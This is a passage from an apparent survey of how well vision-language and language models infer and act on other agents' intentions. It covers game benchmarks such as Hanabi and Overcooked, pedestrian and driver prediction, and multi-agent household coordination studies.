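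| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.0 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 72.9 | 26.5 | −0.5 |
| Guessing or random play | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

In Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and can exchange only a limited number of hints. A team that makes too many mistakes scores nothing, which explains most of the zeros. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the screen about as well as it did with reasoning, but its prediction score fell from 39.0% to 9.8%.

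Xu and colleagues describe a typical error in this game, which is to predict the partner's move from information that only the observer has. Suppose the observer sees that its partner holds a red 1, which would be safe to play. The partner can't see the card and has had no hint about it, so the prediction "plays the red 1" is probably wrong. A robot would make the same mistake if it predicted that the woman would go to the table for her mug, when her flatmate had moved it there while she was at the door.

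The partner's private information also limits how well anyone can predict the partner's next action. The partner sees the observer's cards and may give a hint about one of them, and the observer can't fully anticipate that hint without knowing the cards.

The moves in the Hanabi prediction test all came from games played by Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro, yet Doubao predicted only 32.8% of them correctly, far behind o3. A model therefore can't count on predicting a partner by asking what it would do itself, even if the partner is another copy of it. Doubao's low accuracy may be partly because it misread much of the screen, and some randomness in its choices would also make its moves harder to predict. But Doubao had the best Hanabi return of all fifteen models when it played with a copy of itself, so good teamwork in self-play is weak evidence that a model can predict its partner.

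In Overcooked, each model received four consecutive frames of two people cooking and had to predict one person's next action: move in one of four directions, interact with an object, or stay put. As in the grid example, predicting a different step towards the same pot counts as wrong. This can't fully explain the low scores, because o3 scored 40.5% on the same questions, while most models scored under 28%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised slightly more of the kitchen than o3 but predicted far fewer actions correctly.

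### How much of the problem is visual

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the games well enough, but the average scores they report still include many errors. Each Hanabi screenshot contains 117 pieces of information, so o3's average of 79.7% means it got about 24 of them wrong. In Overcooked, it misread about six of the 20 grid squares. If one of those squares holds the pot, the prediction may fail before the model has even considered the other cook.

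To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions in a board game, a card game and a video game. The reasoning models played slightly better but still fell far short of the reference player. Misread images therefore cause only some of the poor play, and most of it comes from how the models use a correct description. However, this test measured the return, which can also be low for reasons unrelated to reading the other player, such as poor planning. The researchers did not repeat the prediction questions in text.

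Another common error was to ignore the game's history, which contains evidence about the other player's habits and goals that a single screenshot rarely shows. In Breakthrough, models often kept advancing their own pieces and overlooked threats from the opponent.

### Newer models in games

Nobody appears to have published VS-Bench scores for 2026 models. The *VS-Bench* project page shows an earlier version with eight games, in which o4-mini scored 47.8% on prediction, including 58.3% in Hanabi and 31.8% in Overcooked. These scores are also from 2025, so they can't show what current models can do.

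Newer tests measure how well models play games. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games. Specially trained agents came first in 14 of the 16 games for which the researchers could find such agents. The results show that general-purpose models still play fast visual games worse than specialists, but not how well they predict another player.

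*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on a cooking game based on Overcooked. The game has 20 kitchens, some with moving floors or with workspaces that force the cooks to pass items across a counter. GPT-6 Astra completed 35.0% of the orders, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 28.8%. A scripted program completed 21.3%, although it knew the true location of every station, which the models had to find in the image. The other three models completed 7.5–12.5%.

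Depending on the model, 50–85% of commands named a possible action and a correct location. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 70.6%, but it completed only 8.8% of orders. With the full instructions and a shared notebook, each model played each kitchen only once, so small differences between models mean little.

DuoCook is good evidence about visual planning by recent models, but, as Jiao and colleagues say, it doesn't evaluate inference about an independent partner. The same model controls both cooks, and before each decision it receives a text stating what the other cook is doing and where. A variant without the notebook omitted most of the instructions, including the information about the other cook. GPT-6 Astra's completed orders fell from 31 to 21 out of 80, but the results of three of the five models hardly changed. The variant also omitted descriptions of the stations and advice on strategy,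 so the drop can't be attributed to the missing information about the partner.

### Will the pedestrian cross?

On the road, the other agent is usually a stranger, and the observer may have only a second to react. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models two seconds of video from the headset of a person walking in virtual reality among automated shuttles. The models had to predict whether the person would cross or yield within the next second. Always predicting "yield", the more common outcome, would be right 56.7% of the time.

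Without extra training, five general-purpose VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters scored 57.9–63.2%. A smaller system trained specifically for the task scored 72.7%. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-2B reached 77.7%, and GroundVQA, a model already trained on first-person video, reached 78.9%, which is 6.2 percentage points above the specialised system. GroundVQA had answered "yield" almost every time before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did more than bring out an ability it already had.

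Prompting techniques didn't help. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 56.8%, and a more detailed version of that prompt gave 59.4%. Marking the shuttle and the pedestrian's destination in the video gave 60.5%. The step-by-step answers also took 2.3 to 3.8 seconds, so the event the model was supposed to predict would have happened before it answered.

Information about the pedestrian's own movement was more useful. Adding their position and speed raised the same model's accuracy to 65.3%, and also drawing their gaze on the video raised it to 66.4%. Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned with both, beat the specialised system by 14.5%. However, Li and colleagues labelled a clip "cross" if the person moved faster than a threshold for most of the next second. Current speed predicts this partly through momentum, so some of the gain may have little to do with intention.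 A car also wouldn't normally have a pedestrian's headset or gaze data.

*Seeing Beyond Frames* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict from about half a second of dashcam video if a pedestrian would be crossing one second later. With a box drawn around the pedestrian and a description of how the car's speed was changing, the model was right 73% of the time without any extra training. Its precision was 0.96 (96% of the people it predicted would cross did so). Its recall was 0.69, so it missed 31% of those who crossed, which is the more dangerous error for a car.

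The 73% is less impressive than it looks. If A is accuracy, P precision, R recall and p the share of clips in which the person crossed, then

A = 1 − p(1 − R) − pR(1/P − 1)

The second term counts missed crossings and the third counts false alarms. The published figures give p ≈ 0.80, so a program that always answered "crossing" would be right about 80% of the time. Gemini did distinguish people who crossed from people who didn't, since the figures also imply that it recognised nearly nine in ten of those who didn't. But the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.62–0.67 for the older specialised models in the comparison, which suggests that their scores come from a different mix of clips, so Gemini's accuracy can't show that it beat them.

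Adding the car's speed raised accuracy from 64% to 73% when the video had boxes, and from 65% to 70% when it didn't. Giving the coordinates of the boxes as numbers lowered accuracy. The speed may help because people were driving these cars, and a driver who expects someone to step out will often brake. The model may therefore be relying on the driver's prediction. An automated car couldn't benefit from that cue, because it would have to make the prediction before deciding to brake.

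Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang had more success with prompts in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025). GPT-4V, a 2023 model, was right 54% of the time with a simple question. Telling it to look at the pedestrian's posture and limbs raised this to 62%, and describing how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72%. More than half of the improvement came from this new information, whereas the step-by-step prompts in the headset study added none. The researchers chose the best wording using the same clips on which they measured these gains, which tends to exaggerate improvement.

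GPT-4V scored 74%, 81% and 74% on separate test clips from three datasets, while the best specialised models scored 70%, 91% and 73%. Prompting a general model therefore worked about as well as training a specialised one for two of the three datasets. None of these studies of pedestrians tested a frontier model from 2026.

### Manoeuvres that never happened

To predict what another driver will do, a model must first correctly identify what that driver is doing now. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three driving models that write out their reasoning and then output a path for the car. Each simulated scene contained one important object that the researchers had placed there, so they knew exactly what was in it. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether the written reasoning mentioned things that weren't in the scene. Their verdicts agreed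 almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples.

The table gives the percentage of outputs with invented content, rounded to whole numbers, for far (over 20 m), medium-distance (10–20 m) and near objects.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 72 / 60 / 50 | 21 / 20 / 19 | 19 / 18 / 17 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 36 / 55 / 32 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
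| Stopped car blocking the lane | 31 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / no data |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 31 / 39 / 2 | 0 / 40 / 35 | 1 / 12 / 22 |
| Red traffic light | 9 / 2 / 14 | 14 / 18 / 6 | 11 / 11 / 4 |
| Green traffic light | 22 / 12 / 7 | 8 / 18 / 4 | 8 / 15 / 2 |
| Stop sign | 27 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

These rates cover every kind of invention. ORION mostly invented vehicles, and its rates would be even higher if the researchers had counted one phantom car that it reported repeatedly. In the scene with a stopped car in the next lane, the Alpamayo models' reasoning contained inventions in 12–40% of outputs at medium and near range. Most of these were manoeuvres wrongly attributed to real cars, as when one model described a stationary white sedan as overtaking.

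When the stopped car blocked the lane, the same two models did not describe any events that hadn't happened. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a single dominant obstacle makes the driving decision clear. A parked car in the next lane leaves more room to misinterpret what it is doing, and traffic in that lane often does move. An observer that expects a stationary car to pull ahead because of an event that never occurred has made a wrong prediction, even if the rest of its reasoning is sensible.

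The simulator may exaggerate the problem for Alpamayo, which was trained on real-world video. ORION was trained on data from the same simulator, so an unfamiliar environment can't explain its high rates.

### Another car's speed and one's own

A moving observer also has to separate its own motion from everyone else's. For two cars on a straight road,

v_other = v_own + v_relative

If a car drives at 30 km/h and the gap to the car ahead shrinks at 30 km/h (a relative speed of −30 km/h), the car ahead is standing still. An observer that knows its own speed but misjudges the relative speed may conclude that the car ahead is moving.

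Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, found errors of this kind in ten open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to estimate a marked vehicle's speed from either one frame or five frames covering two seconds of real driving. When choosing between stopped, slow and faster, the best model scored 43.3%, against 33.3% for guessing. When asked for a number, the best model had an average error of 10.5 km/h. Always answering 0.7 km/h would have given an average error of 11.7 km/h, because more than half of the marked vehicles were stationary.

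The researchers then stated the observing car's own speed in the prompt. With a single frame, the correlation between the models' estimates and that speed rose from 0.29 to 0.77, while the correlation with the marked vehicle's actual speed rose only from 0.27 to 0.32. With five frames, the correlations were 0.84 with the observing car's speed and 0.34 with the marked vehicle's. The models had therefore mostly relied on the speed they were given instead of combining it with the other vehicle's motion.

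They also relied on the figure when it was false. In a separate test on six of the models, the researchers supplied a speed from the wrong class and asked how fast the observing car was going. The typical score fell to 11%, well below chance, even though the video contradicted the prompt. Shuffling the earlier frames usually made little difference, so the models made little use of the order of events, which carries the evidence of motion.

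To find where the information gets lost, Winter and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activity inside six models, much as Matiisen and colleagues had done with their landmark agents. After five frames, the classifiers identified the observing car's own speed class with scores of 74–82%, while the models' written answers scored only 23–41%. Much of the information was therefore present in the models but missing from their answers. For the marked vehicle, the classifiers scored just 29–50%, so a better way of asking would probably not have helped much.

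Marking the vehicle to watch in every frame brought no improvement on average, so the models had not simply lost track of it. Training on the task raised Qwen3-VL's score for the other vehicle's speed class from 30.5% to 71.0% and reduced its average error from 15.5 to 8.8 km/h. Larger models may also do better, but the study didn't include them.

The same study shows why models should always be compared with simple rules. When the models had to propose the observing car's speed three seconds ahead, their smallest average error was 10.6 km/h. Assuming the car would keep its current speed gave an error of 4.1 km/h.

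### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

In traffic, most errors start with the perception of motion. A model that reports a parked car as overtaking, or can't estimate another vehicle's speed, has made a mistake before it starts inferring the driver's intention. In one clip from the headset study, Qwen concluded that the shuttle was moving and had already passed, when the shuttle had stopped to let the pedestrian go. Games such as Breakthrough and Kuhn poker avoid this problem because a still picture shows nearly everything that matters. The best models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read those pictures almost perfectly, so most of their remaining errors must come from reasoning about the other player or from moves that nobody could predict. Not every model reads the pictures this well, and GPT-4.1 recognised only 67.0% of the squares in Breakthrough. Overcooked and Pong require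 both perceiving motion and reasoning about the other player, and the scores alone don't show which of the two causes the errors.

In both the Hanabi error and the speed error, the observer substitutes something of its own for a fact about the other agent, but the two errors need different remedies. Radar can measure another car's speed directly, and the planner can use that figure without querying a VLM. Because no sensor can measure what a Hanabi player knows about their own cards, the observer needs a record of the hints each player has received, like the record of events that PDDL-MIND keeps for its stories.

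Better perception, such as from radar, would not completely solve the traffic problem. Li and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the shuttle's true position and speed as text, which should have corrected any misreading of its motion. Accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 63.2% without that information. The model either failed to use the numbers or couldn't predict from them how a pedestrian would respond.

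## Planning around a partner's inferred intention

A prediction about the woman in the kitchen is useful to the robot only if it changes what the robot does. If the robot expects her to fill the kettle, it can leave the tap free and fetch the milk. To choose well, it has to work out what the kitchen will look like after both of them have acted, so a wrong prediction about her can spoil its plan.

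### How COMBO turns a guess into a plan

*COMBO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system that plans this way from images and tests it on two simulated tabletop tasks. In TDW-Cook, two agents prepare dishes and share one cutting board, which they also use to pass food to each other. In TDW-Game, three or four agents pass puzzle pieces around until every piece is in the right box. Each agent sees the table only from its own position, and the agents can't talk.

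Suppose Alice, the observer, is holding a tomato that Bob needs, and the cutting board is empty. COMBO first combines Alice's recent views into one picture of the table from above, and an image-generating model fills in the parts she hasn't seen. One step of the search then works as follows:

1. The Action Proposer suggests three things Alice could do, such as putting the tomato on the board, fetching another ingredient or waiting.
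2. The Intent Tracker receives the last few pictures and names Bob's next action.
3. For each of Alice's three options, a video model generates what the table would look like after she and Bob had both acted.
4. The Outcome Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain in each case.

COMBO keeps the three best results and repeats the process from each generated picture, up to three steps ahead. One search therefore uses seven guesses about Bob and 21 generated outcomes. Alice takes the first action of the best plan, and the search restarts from what she now sees.

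Despite its name, the Intent Tracker predicts Bob's next action. Its predictions can still reflect something about his aims, because its input includes his recent behaviour. In one example, the table looks the same in two episodes, but Bob has been working on his own recipe first in one and helping Alice in the other, and the tracker predicts a different action in each. The Intent Tracker, Action Proposer and Outcome Evaluator are all fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 with 7 billion parameters.

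### What a wrong guess does to the search

The tracker supplies a single guess, and the search compares Alice's options assuming that guess is right. The search can therefore choose badly even when the tracker correctly predicts Bob's most likely action. Suppose putting the tomato on the board would leave six steps if Bob waits, but nine if he puts his bread there at the same moment. Fetching another ingredient would leave seven steps either way. If the tracker predicts that Bob will wait, the search chooses the board. But if there is only a 60% chance that he will wait, the board leaves 7.2 steps on average, so fetching the ingredient is better.

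Errors also accumulate with depth. If the tracker is right with probability q at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right at all D steps is

q^D

The tracker was right 79.4% of the time on test data, so its chance of being right three times in a row is about 50%. In TDW-Game, people judged the video model's pictures correct in 75% of 20 samples with several agents acting, and one mistake showed the same puzzle piece in two places. Including the video model's errors reduces the chance of three correct steps to about 21%. The actual chance could be lower, because from the second step onwards the tracker works from generated pictures, which may already contain a mistake.

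Many wrong guesses don't change which action is best, and Alice replans after every real step. The results suggest that this helps a lot. Without retraining, the tracker was right only 64.6% of the time in the three-agent version of TDW-Game and 75.8% in the two-agent version, yet COMBO completed every test episode in both. Searching further ahead also helped overall. Over ten episodes, COMBO succeeded 50% of the time with a one-step search and 100% with a three-step search, although the longer search also kept more plans at each step.

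Zhang and colleagues then removed the Intent Tracker. The table shows success rates over 20 episodes with each partner.

| Task and partner | With the tracker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| TDW-Game, partners pass pieces clockwise | 100% | 65% |
| TDW-Game, partners pass pieces anticlockwise | 100% | 60% |
| TDW-Cook, partner does its own recipe first | 90% | 80% |
| TDW-Cook, partner does Alice's recipe first | 100% | 80% |

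In TDW-Game, the tracker clearly mattered. Successful episodes were slightly shorter on average without it, but that average excludes the failures, which were probably the harder episodes. In TDW-Cook, the differences were only two and four episodes, so they could be due to chance. The rest of the system mattered more there, since a LLaVA model that chose actions directly succeeded in only 35% and 50% of episodes.

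All these partners followed simple scripts, which makes them easier to predict than people. In a small test with a real robot arm and a person, COMBO completed four of five puzzles.

### Observing, sharing and predicting

COMBO's designers trained its tracker to infer a partner's intention. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to instead tell a general-purpose language model to predict what its partner will do before acting. They used 1,000 household tasks from PARTNR, a benchmark in which a robot and a simulated human do chores together, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Separate copies of the same language model controlled the robot and the simulated human, which couldn't send each other messages.

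The models received text, not images. The simulator gave each agent an exact list of the objects in its view and carried out the agent's commands without adding errors. Mistakes in vision or movement therefore can't explain the results, and a robot with a camera would probably do worse.

The researchers varied whether agents could observe each other, whether they shared what they knew about objects, and whether the model had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. Observation and sharing were possible only when both agents were in the same room. Agents that could observe each other each received a short description of the other's behaviour, such as "Picking apple_0". The shared knowledge covered objects that either agent had seen earlier, but not who had seen or moved them. Testing all eight combinations with four models took 32 runs.

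The next table gives the results without prediction. Each cell shows wasted effort (the percentage of actions that moved things unnecessarily), followed by the number of simulator steps.

| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view only | 62.3 / 4,214 | 39.4 / 3,056 | 44.3 / 4,118 | 38.2 / 3,857 |
| Shared knowledge | 69.6 / 4,914 | 43.0 / 3,041 | 38.2 / 3,081 | 34.8 / 2,951 |
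| Partner's behaviour | 58.5 / 4,022 | 36.5 / 3,425 | 33.0 / 3,193 | 28.1 / 3,112 |
| Both | 58.5 / 3,781 | 36.5 / 3,095 | 33.3 / 2,911 | 27.5 / 2,794 |

Every model wasted less effort when agents could observe their partners. An agent that sees its partner picking up an apple has less reason to go for the same one. But part of the benefit may have come from information about the objects the partner could see at that moment, which this setting also gave each agent.

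Sharing knowledge meant the stronger models had to search less, which cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek and barely changed how many tasks they completed. But it made the smallest model slower and lowered its success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that this model couldn't infer why new objects had appeared in its records, so it went after objects its partner was already handling. They didn't test this directly. One way to test it would be to label each piece of information with the agent it came from.

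Better knowledge of the house can't prevent most of the duplicated work, because two agents that both know where the apple is can still both decide to fetch it. When the two Llama models were told where everything was at all times, episodes became 43% shorter, but 94% of the smaller model's wasted effort and 86% of the larger one's remained.

The team's overall score also doesn't show how the work is divided. The robot completed 52–61% of the subtasks in every run, but in 25 of the 32 runs the simulated human did more of its planning after its partner had finished than the robot did. This is probably because only the human could clean, fill or switch things on, and these steps often have to wait until the robot has moved the objects. A household robot could do more than half the chores and still leave the person working alone at the end. Without prediction, combining observation of the partner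 with knowledge sharing shortened this final period for every model.

### Predictions that made the team worse

Asking the models to predict their partners lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of tasks completed without prediction, then with it.

| Information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
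| Own view only | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Shared knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's behaviour | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences, including the one improvement, could be noise. But noise alone would be very unlikely to lower 15 of 16 results.

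The predictions were poor, and how poor depends on the scoring. The two agents don't plan at the same time, so the partner is usually mid-action when the model makes its prediction. Suppose the partner is carrying a cup to the living-room table and will then put it down. The lenient score accepts either "walk to the table" or "place the cup". The strict score accepts only "place the cup", because a model can get "walk to the table" right just by recognising what the partner is already doing.

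Even on the lenient score, the best model, Llama 70B, named the right type of action only about 56% of the time, and the right action with all its details about 34% of the time. On the strict score, its best results for the type of action were 35.4% when the robot predicted the human's action and 33.3% when the human predicted the robot's. These rose to 43.8% and 45.9% when the model was given every object's location.

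Observing the partner also helped prediction less when measured by the strict score. It raised Llama 70B's lenient scores by about 14 percentage points, but its strict scores by only about 7. When the model already knew the whole house, observing the partner improved only the lenient scores. A description such as "walking in the hallway" reveals the partner's current action, but not necessarily the next one.

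### Why prediction might do harm

The simplest explanation is that the models acted on wrong predictions. If the robot wrongly expects the human to fetch the last plate, it may leave the plate alone, and nobody fetches it. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation well. As more information raised its robot's lenient accuracy from 27.9% to 49.0%, the loss from prediction shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. But Llama 70B's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 55.5% while its loss grew from 3.1 points to 4.7.

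If agents mostly failed because each left a single job to the other, the failed tasks should also have been closer to completion than before. They were closer in only eight of the 16 comparisons. In every run, failed tasks were on average between 38% and 53% complete.

Another possibility is that the extra work of predicting interfered with choosing an action. The instruction made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions. The models also had to fit their predictions and their reasoning about both agents into the same limit of 250 tokens (pieces of text) per decision, so they may have had less room to reason about their own action. Descriptions of the partner's behaviour also lengthened the prompt, yet they slightly raised the success rates of the three larger models, so extra text isn't always harmful. But writing a prediction may be more distracting than reading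 a description.

The agents may also have adjusted to each other too much. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that agents with predictions got out of each other's way more often. In every run with prediction, both agents had to predict what the other would do. If each predicts that the other will take the plate and leaves it for them, neither takes it and both predictions are wrong.

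Even when the agents had complete knowledge of the house, prediction lowered success in all four comparisons, by 6.2 and 2.3 points for Llama 8B and by 1.6 and 0.6 points for Llama 70B. Limited observation therefore can't be the only reason prediction hurts. The losses for Llama 70B are small enough to be noise, however, so better information may remove most of the harm for a capable model.

The study can't separate the other explanations. Researchers could do so by giving the models correct predictions, asking them an unrelated question of the same length, or letting only one of the two agents predict. If even correct predictions didn't help, the problem would be in how the models use them. The four models were far from the strongest available in October 2026, so the effect might be smaller in stronger ones.

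### When both partners expect the other to switch

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how two agents can fail to coordinate because both reason about each other in the same way. In the game it uses, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. Both get five points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each can earn at most 75 points over 15 rounds. In the simplest version, each player sees only what the other chose in the previous round.

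How a player reasons depends on its order of theory of mind:

- An order-0 player doesn't think about the other's reasoning. It treats the other's last choice as a fixed part of the situation and chooses the opposite.
- An order-1 player assumes that the other is order 0. It expects the other to switch away from its own last choice, and so it stays where it is.
- An order-2 player assumes that the other is order 1. It expects the other to stay, and so it chooses the opposite of the other's last choice.

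Suppose both players have just chosen A and earned nothing. The next table shows what each pair does.

| Orders of the two players | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Points after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | A, A | B, A | B, A | B, A | 75 |
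| 2 and 1 | A, A | B, A | B, A | B, A | 75 |

Two order-1 players each expect the other to switch, so neither does. An order-0 player and an order-1 player succeed at once, because one switches and the other stays. A player is therefore well matched to its partner when its depth of reasoning is one order above or below the partner's. Order 0 and order 2 lead to the same choices in this game, so more depth is no advantage in itself.

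Mu and colleagues ran the game with Llama 3.3 70B, which read the situation as text, and got exactly these scores. They also tested the model in a small grid where two agents had to pass each other to reach their targets. Matched pairs needed about six steps, while mismatched pairs took 23 to 30, with a limit of 30. In a version of Overcooked, matched pairs took 44 to 51 steps and mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, with a limit of 100.

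An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can try to infer it. The study's adaptive agent predicts what an order-0, an order-1 and an order-2 partner would each do, then checks which predictions were right. One version always assumes that its partner has the order whose predictions have been wrong least often so far. It scored 75 with order-0 and order-2 partners and 70 with order-1 partners. It lost one round with the order-1 partner because it began by assuming order 0, so it stayed, expecting its partner to switch, but its partner stayed too.

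Two copies of this agent scored zero. Both begin by expecting the other to switch, so both stay. Each concludes that the other is order 1 and will stay again, so both switch. All three orders now have one mistake each, and both copies go back to assuming order 0. They always learn the same thing at the same time, so they never make different choices.

A bit of randomness solves this. The other version of the agent gives each order a weight w, which starts at 1, and after every wrong prediction changes it to

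w × e⁻¹

It then picks an order at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Two copies of this version averaged 68 points together, because they eventually picked different orders. With partners that followed a fixed order, the randomness lowered its score only slightly, to 70–73.

Matching mattered less in a version of the game with three ways to succeed instead of two and more randomness in the model's answers. Mismatched pairs scored 41–66 in that version, and matched pairs scored 47–74. The researchers made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

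This kind of mismatch might explain some of the harm in the household study, where two copies of the same model received the same instruction to predict. But those agents had different abilities and rarely decided at the same moment, both of which make a deadlock easier to avoid. Nobody has measured how often they were waiting for each other.

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to assign roles in advance. *CoLF* (Despature, Shibata and Matsubara, 2026) does this with two four-legged robots that push a box towards an object named in an instruction, such as a chair. Each robot has its own camera and uses a model that marks the part of an image matching a phrase. If there are two similar chairs, the robots may pick different ones and push in different directions. In CoLF, only the leader knows the destination. The follower sees the box and learns during training to predict what the leader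 will do.

In a simulation with two similar landmarks, the robots brought the box close to the correct one in 79% of trials. The rate was 34% without the training in prediction and 29% when both robots looked for the landmark themselves. With real robots, CoLF succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 11 of 25 when both robots chose the destination.

Prediction helped here, unlike in the household study. The follower learned prediction and action together over many training runs, whereas the household models had to predict without any practice. The leader also didn't adjust its plan to predictions about the follower, so the two robots couldn't end up waiting for each other. However, everything depends on the leader, which Despature and colleagues assume always identifies the box and the destination correctly.

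### Working with an unfamiliar partner

A robot that meets someone new can't rely on agreed roles or shared training, but it can watch briefly and decide what kind of partner it has. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tested this in Overcooked with five types of teammate, including one that concentrated on putting onions in the pot and another that concentrated on fetching plates. The researchers had already trained a suitable policy for working with each type.

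The system observes the first 20 of 400 steps. A program then summarises the teammate's behaviour in text, including, for example, how long the teammate spent near the plates. GPT-5 receives this summary but no images. It compares the summary with a description of each teammate type and with five similar examples from earlier games, then names the teammate's type. The agent uses the matching policy for the rest of the game.

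The table shows how often each method identified the type correctly, followed by the team's score, in three kitchens.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy for every teammate | none / 46 | none / 190 | none / 44 |
| GPT-5 without examples | 66% / 103 | 39% / 150 | 35% / 66 |
| GPT-5 with examples | 92% / 121 | 77% / 182 | 96% / 146 |
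| Logistic regression | 96% / 130 | 69% / 201 | 81% / 140 |
| Knowing the type from the start | 100% / 188 | 100% / 272 | 100% / 188 |

GPT-5 did much better with the examples, but logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well using the same kind of summary. Most of the useful information was evidently in the summary, and the language model added little.

More accurate classification also didn't always improve teamwork. In Asymmetric Advantage, GPT-5 with examples identified more teammates correctly than logistic regression, but its team scored lower than logistic regression's and slightly lower than a team that never adapted. These scores varied between runs, so the order may not be reliable. Still, accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas some mistakes hardly affect the game and others lead to a policy that clashes with the teammate's.

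Watching for longer can also lower the score. In Coordination Ring, observing for 20 steps gave the best accuracy and score. With five steps, the classification was close to guessing. With 40 or 80, the agent spent longer using a policy that didn't suit its teammate, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that the pair then found it harder to break out of poor habits. The system also always chooses one of its five types, so it has no good way to handle a teammate who fits none of them.

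A robot could learn what a particular partner is able to do instead of sorting partners into types. The woman in the kitchen may be unable to reach the top shelf, whether she is making coffee or baking a cake. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates such capabilities without a language model. It generates many hypothetical partners with different capabilities, plans the task with each, and keeps the ones whose plans resemble what happened. This is a form of inverse planning applied to abilities instead of goals.

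In a simulated household, the system learned its partner's capabilities almost perfectly after five tasks. Its plans also came to agree with the partner's about who should do what. For a partner who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, their plans overlapped by more than 95%. Each action had a known cost, so once the system knew what its partner could do, there was usually one best way to divide the work.

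Overcooked usually offers several equally good ways to proceed. The system again learned much of what its partner could do, and it assigned fewer jobs its partner couldn't do. But two of the three types of partner had to correct the robot's actions about as often as before. The robot may know that its partner can both chop tomatoes and fetch plates, but not which they will do first.

The same ambiguity makes it harder to infer real people's capabilities. A player who never picks up a tomato may be unable to, or may have left the tomatoes to the robot. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants, whose abilities the game restricted in known ways. When the system compared each game with a single ideal plan, it rejected nearly all its hypotheses and got 46–75% of the capabilities wrong, depending on the restrictions. When it compared each game with up to 50 different plans,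 the error fell to 27–39%.

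## Whether a model uses what it has inferred when it acts

Suppose the woman walks to the windowsill for her mug, not knowing that her flatmate has moved it to the table, and the robot fills the watering can for her. The robot's model may have failed to infer that she missed the move, or it may have inferred this but not used it when choosing an action. Better perception or memory, such as a record of who was in the room, would fix the first fault but not the second, which requires changing how the model gets from an inference to an action, through prompting, training or ordinary planning software. In an intermediate case, the model infers what she believes if asked about it, but not when asked only what to do.

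The wrong action looks the same in all three cases. In ToM-SSI, the stronger models often got the perception question wrong, which suggests that they had not made the inference. It is less clear why the household models did worse when told to predict their partners.

Tests with written stories suggest that models can be much better at inferring mental states than at using them. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions with two options each. It identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was consistently applying a wrong rule. Reminding it of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, so it had not been making full use of what it could infer. Even with the reminder, it did only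 13 points better than guessing.

### Measuring how much goes unused

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, give a way to separate the two faults mathematically. Let U(a, s) be the value of action a in situation s, and let E be the average over the situations the model considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The expected loss from choosing a is then the sum of two parts:

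R = maxₐ′ E[U(a′, s)] − E[U(a, s)]

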